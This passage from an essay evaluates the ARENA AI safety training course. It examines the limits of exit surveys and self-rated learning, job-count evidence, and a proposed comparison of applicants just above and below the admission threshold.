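Nanda's group in the MATS programme used the materials extensively in its training phase, and 6 of its 15 members ranked them among their three most helpful resources. This is better evidence that people learned from the materials than visitor numbers are. It also raises less concern about capabilities than anonymous visits to the website, because the group's members were already training to do alignment research. ML4Good, another training programme, had asked to use parts of the materials, and O'Rourke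 and McDougall had heard from people hoping to run an interpretability programme in Southeast Asia.

Studying alone can take much less time than attending the course. One student's log, *ARENA learning experience*, adds up to 42.7 hours, less than a fifth of the 240 hours that the organisers set aside for each participant in London. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* also warns that people without a partner or teaching assistant should expect to get stuck more often and for longer. The interpretability week now contains nine days of material, so even people on the course complete only part of it.

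In 2026, ARENA moved its materials to a new website that brings all the chapters together. It planned to add user accounts and progress trackers for people studying independently or through other AI safety programmes. The trackers could show how many people finish the exercises, which the 2023 visitor count could not. ARENA would still have to ask those people how they later used the skills.

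## What an exit survey cannot show, and later attempts to do better

### Missing answers and friendly ones

ARENA's 2023 exit survey drew 16 answers from a cohort of unknown size. Suppose that 20 people took the course, that 12 of the 16 who answered agreed with a statement, and that the other four didn't answer. If all four would have disagreed, true agreement is 12/20, or 60%. If all four would have agreed, it is 16/20, or 80%. The survey figure would be 75%, and nothing in the answers themselves can narrow the range. In general, if a people out of n respondents agree and m people don't answer, true agreement lies between

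a / (n + m) and (a + m) / (n + m)

The width of that range is m / (n + m), which is simply the share of people who didn't answer.

This can make a rating nearly useless. In the fourth cohort, in autumn 2024, 12 of ARENA's 33 participants filled in a feedback form on the new evaluations week and gave it an average of 4.9 out of 7 for enjoyment. The average across all 33 would have been 2.4 if the other 21 had all given it 1, and 6.2 if they had all given it 7. Neither extreme is likely, but people who skip a feedback form may well differ from those who fill it in.

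An exit survey can mislead even when everyone answers it. All five career statements in 2023 described a benefit, and people tend to agree with statements they are given. The organisers could have checked for this by giving half the participants statements worded the opposite way. Participants were also answering people they had just spent six weeks with. Recruiters later asked those same people for promising names, so anyone hoping for a recommendation had a reason to be kind. An outsider could collect the answers anonymously, using private codes to match each person's first and last surveys.

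### Feeling that one has learned

The 2023 survey asked people to judge their own learning, which is hard to do accurately. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, tested this on 149 Harvard physics students, whom they randomly split into two groups for two classes. In the first class, one group listened to a polished lecture while the other tried the same problems in small teams before seeing the solutions. The groups then swapped formats. After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test.

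Students in the active classes scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread.) Students can easily mistake a smooth lecture for understanding and feel that they are failing to learn when they struggle with a problem. The researchers interviewed 17 students, and 15 of them found the active classes disjointed.

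ARENA is mostly active learning, so this bias would lead its participants to underrate what they had learned. It is also a reason not to treat the low structure scores for the later chapters in 2023 as a measure of how much people learned from them.

However, the bias doesn't always go in that direction. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, ran a similar trial with 146 medical students. Active sessions raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and the feeling of learning by 0.56. Among students with better past grades, the feeling of learning rose by 0.48 but test scores rose by 0.05, too little to distinguish from no gain. That result is the more worrying one for a course that selects strong applicants.

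Both trials measured single classes, so neither shows how much to correct self-reports from a course lasting several weeks. Experience may help people judge their own learning, since in the physics trial, feelings of learning tracked test scores more closely among students who already knew more physics. ARENA's participants are mostly capable programmers, and some noticed in 2023 that ready-made libraries had taught them little. Test results would still be better evidence than their impressions.

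### Ratings before and after

The fourth cohort answered surveys on the first and last days, although ARENA based most of its analysis on the last-day answers. By 2026, it was asking about the same skills both times. ARENA surveyed all 29 people in the seventh cohort, and ARENA surveyed all 26 who completed the eighth. One person had left the eighth partway through, so the final answers omit whatever that person thought of it. These are the average self-ratings out of 10:

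| Skill | Seventh cohort, before | After | Eighth cohort, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 or 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.5 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Building a DQN agent | 6.1 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| Building a PPO agent | 5.5 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 |

ARENA gives both figures for the eighth cohort's final interpretability rating.

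A baseline survey is a big improvement on the 2023 exit survey, but a course can change the standard by which people rate themselves, as Howard (1980) warned in *Response-Shift Bias*. Someone who has read a little about reinforcement learning might rate their knowledge 4 before the course. After a week of exercises, they realise how large the subject is and would now rate their earlier knowledge 2. If they rate themselves 6 at the end, the surveys record a gain of 2 points, although by their new standard they gained 4. A control group doesn't solve this, because only the people who took the course have changed their standard.

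The eighth cohort's figures may reflect such a shift. Ratings for reinforcement learning in general rose by 3 points, while ratings for building the two kinds of agent rose by 4.6 and 4.7. The general rating could have risen less because a field looks bigger the more one learns about it, while the task of building a particular program stays the same. The gap was much smaller in the seventh cohort, so the evidence is weak.

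Howard recommended asking people at the end of a course to rate their starting level again. ARENA tried something similar with its seventh cohort, whose final survey asked, "in hindsight, how accurately do you think you assessed your own knowledge" in the survey five weeks earlier. ARENA wanted to account for the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. Roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In the eighth cohort, most people thought they had been broadly accurate, a significant minority said they had underrated themselves, and two said they had overrated themselves.

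People who started out better than they thought gained less than their ratings suggest. If their hindsight is right, the eighth cohort's reported average gain is probably somewhat too high, which is the opposite of what the agent-building figures suggest. ARENA reports the direction of people's errors but not their size, so nobody can calculate a corrected average. Asking people for a new starting score out of 10 on the final survey would make this possible, but people misremember, and *The inclusion of then-test questions in post-test questionnaires* (2012) provides evidence that adding such questions changes people's other answers on that survey. ARENA could check for this effect by asking only a random half of the cohort and comparing the two halves' final ratings.

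### How long it would have taken alone

Even a perfectly measured gain would not be the effect of the course, because participants would have spent those weeks doing something else. For each person,

effect = outcome with the course − outcome without it

and nobody can observe the second outcome for someone who attended. ARENA asks participants to estimate part of it: how long they would have needed to learn the material on their own. The average answer was 10.2 weeks in the fourth cohort, 9.4 in the seventh and 9.6 in the eighth, compared with four taught weeks on the course.

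ARENA reports that the eighth cohort estimated it would have taken them 3.3 weeks to learn the reinforcement learning material alone, 2.6 for the fundamentals, 2.4 for interpretability and 1.3 for evaluations. Each subject took one week on the course. Of the three main subjects, evaluations had the largest rise in self-rated skill, yet participants thought they could have learned it alone almost as quickly. Participants can therefore report a large gain in skill even when being in London helped them little.

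People may not be able to make these estimates well. In *Retrospective Pretest and Counterfactual Self-Report*, Lam and Valencia (2019) asked 81 graduate students in education to rate their current research skills on a seven-point scale. Then 41 of them, chosen at random, rated their skills just before starting their degree, and the other 40 rated what their skills would be if they had never enrolled. The averages were 3.17 and 3.10, a difference well within chance. The students had been enrolled for about two and a half years on average, and many would presumably have learned something elsewhere in that time. Lam and Valencia suspect that people who can't imagine the alternative recall where they started instead.

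Their sample was small, and estimating weeks of study is a different task from estimating a level of skill. But ARENA's participants face a similar difficulty, because they have to imagine studying without the help they have just received. An estimate in weeks also makes sense only if they would have finished. One member of the eighth cohort said the main benefit was not speed but "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Without the program, that person would probably not have learned the material at all, so 9.6 weeks is the wrong comparison.

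### Jobs that came before the course

Job counts can overstate a course's effect, though they seem like firmer evidence than ratings. Six of the 26 people in the eighth cohort (23%) finished the course with full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but ARENA discloses that employers had offered all six jobs before the course began. The course therefore had no effect on whether those six people got their jobs. It may have made them better at the work, but a count of jobs can't measure that benefit.

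The fifth cohort had the same problem. Eight people held confirmed offers at the end, but ARENA noted that most had them before they arrived and had come largely to prepare for the roles. Four people in the fourth cohort had jobs at the end, and a commenter on ARENA's report asked how they had completed full hiring processes in about four weeks and what would have happened without the course. One simple explanation would be that they had offers before the course, though ARENA didn't say when the offers were made.

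Six more people in the eighth cohort were in hiring processes when the course ended, and two of them said this was a direct result of attending. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements". They are the most relevant cases in its career figures, but calling them placements is premature because neither had yet been hired.

Graduates of a selective course can have impressive careers even if the teaching didn't help them. A MATS research manager, who wrote *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, pointed to ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA. At least four of its participants had gone on to elite AI safety fellowships, but the manager suspected that they would have had a very good chance anyway, because the courses and fellowships select for similar qualities. James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, replied that the same record could show that a structured curriculum makes people better applicants.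 Both explanations fit the facts, and more success stories wouldn't help to choose between them.

### Comparing people on either side of the line

ARENA is typical in lacking a comparison group. In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes that train or support people entering the field, including ARENA and MATS. None had published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their career claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had defined its measures of success before a cohort began.

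Thomas-Walters acknowledged that these programmes are small, busy and mostly run by people without evaluation training. But they already score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so they have much of what they need to compare participants with rejected applicants. ARENA's eighth course attracted 571 applications.

Comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected would be unfair, because the admitted group was stronger from the start. Thomas-Walters instead proposed a regression discontinuity design, which concentrates on applicants close to the admission threshold. It would work like this:

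1. Before looking at any results, the programmes publish their measure of success. Thomas-Walters suggested working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure.
2. They retrieve old application scores and mark the score that separated acceptance from rejection.
3. They look up what people on both sides went on to do. Much of this is on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings, so rejected applicants needn't answer a survey. Ideally, the person recording outcomes doesn't know who was admitted.
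4. They plot success against application score and fit a separate trend on each side of the threshold.
5. They measure the jump between the two trends where they meet the threshold.

If c is the threshold, the estimate is

effect at c = expected success just above c − expected success just below c

As an invented example, suppose 60% of all admitted applicants and 15% of rejected ones end up in AI safety. The 45-point gap combines the course's effect with the difference in ability between the two groups. If the trends reach 45% just above the admission threshold and 35% just below it, the estimated effect is 10 points.

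The method assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the threshold, which is plausible if selectors can't reliably distinguish applicants just above it from those just below. Thomas-Walters cited a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers, made at an early stage and again in retrospect. The average rating barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. With errors that large, a gap of a few tenths of a point between two applicants means very little.

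ARENA would have to adapt the design. It selects people in several stages, so it would need a single score or a consistent ranking. Some people also turn down places, and eight of the 35 applicants selected for the eighth cohort couldn't attend. People who can free up five weeks may differ from those who can't, so the fair comparison is between people who received an offer and people who didn't. Thomas-Walters also thought programmes would need past applicants' consent or a documented legal basis for using their data in this way.

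### Objections to the near-miss comparison

Thomas-Walters accepted that most cohorts are too small. If about half of each group found safety jobs, comparing 30 admitted people with 30 near misses would leave a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points. Pooling ten such cohorts would cut it to about 8 points. Even this is optimistic, because only some of each cohort are near the threshold. She proposed pooling data across programmes, although the result would then be less informative about any one of them. If that proved impossible, she would compare admitted people with near misses without fitting the trends. ARENA could also pool its own cohorts, since it has run several with a similar structure. Failing to detect an effect would still not prove that there was none.

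A commenter who had worked with ML4Good argued that most of a course's value may come from its best few participants. In a group of 15, the top three might achieve more than the other 12 combined, and a near-miss comparison would not measure the course's effect on them. Another commenter worried that one person might account for about half of a cohort's impact. Thomas-Walters replied to the second commenter that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a course, so the course may make more difference to marginal applicants. That's plausible, but getting an exceptional researcher started a year earlier could be worth more than bringing in several average ones. She agreed that her design could help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but was less suited to deciding whether a programme should exist.

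The commenter from ML4Good also objected that some programmes admit everyone who meets a fixed standard, so their threshold isn't arbitrary. That doesn't rule out the method, which needs people on either side of the threshold to be similar, however it was set. The same commenter expected little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates.

A lottery among borderline applicants would make the comparison even cleaner. Random selection is difficult at MATS because mentors choose their own participants. ARENA's participants don't need a mentor to accept them, so the program could more easily draw lots for its last few places. It would have to tell applicants beforehand and repeat the lottery over several cohorts to collect enough cases.

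### Skills or a signal

ARENA has already analysed some data of this kind but hasn't published the analysis. In the discussion under *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, Hindmarch said it had found that attending made a difference for applicants on the margin. He added that signalling could explain this, because employers and fellowships may treat a place at ARENA as proof of ability, whatever people learn there. Outsiders can't judge how strong the result is without the numbers or the method. It is still encouraging and would be worth publishing even with the caveat about signalling.

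Comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who narrowly missed out can't separate these explanations, because the accepted group gets both the teaching and the programme's name on their CV. One former participant listed "the validation of being accepted" among the most valuable things about ARENA, along with confidence, relationships and contact with other researchers. Acceptance alone might encourage someone to apply for jobs they would otherwise have thought out of reach.

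To separate the effect of its teaching from the course's value as a signal to employers, ARENA could give attendees and a comparison group the same practical test some months later, marked by someone who doesn't know who attended. If it admitted qualified applicants by lottery, it could also give the losers a certificate stating that they had met the standard for admission, as one commenter on the audit suggested. Both groups would then have much of the same signal, so any remaining difference would be more likely to come from the course. The signal is useful because it can save employers time in finding good candidates, but a coding test and an interview could provide much of it without five weeks of teaching.

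### Whether someone else would have filled the post

Even if ARENA causes a participant to get a job they would not otherwise have had, the employer might have hired someone equally good instead. In that case, the course has helped one candidate at another's expense without improving the employer's safety work. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes had published anything on this.

An employer gains the difference between the person hired and the next-best candidate, plus any time saved filling the post. This gain could be large for a rare specialist and close to zero for a junior post with many strong applicants. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed talent shortages in the field, estimated that research programmes would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, and suggested that the field was short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If that is right, another capable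 junior researcher may add less than one would infer from a placement rate.

Thomas-Walters suggested asking the hiring manager, at the time of hiring, who else had reached the final round and what the manager would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. The effect is much larger if the post would have stayed empty than if there was an equally good runner-up. It would also help to know what the runner-up did next, because the field may still have gained a researcher if the runner-up took another safety job, but may only have replaced one researcher with another if the runner-up left for other work.
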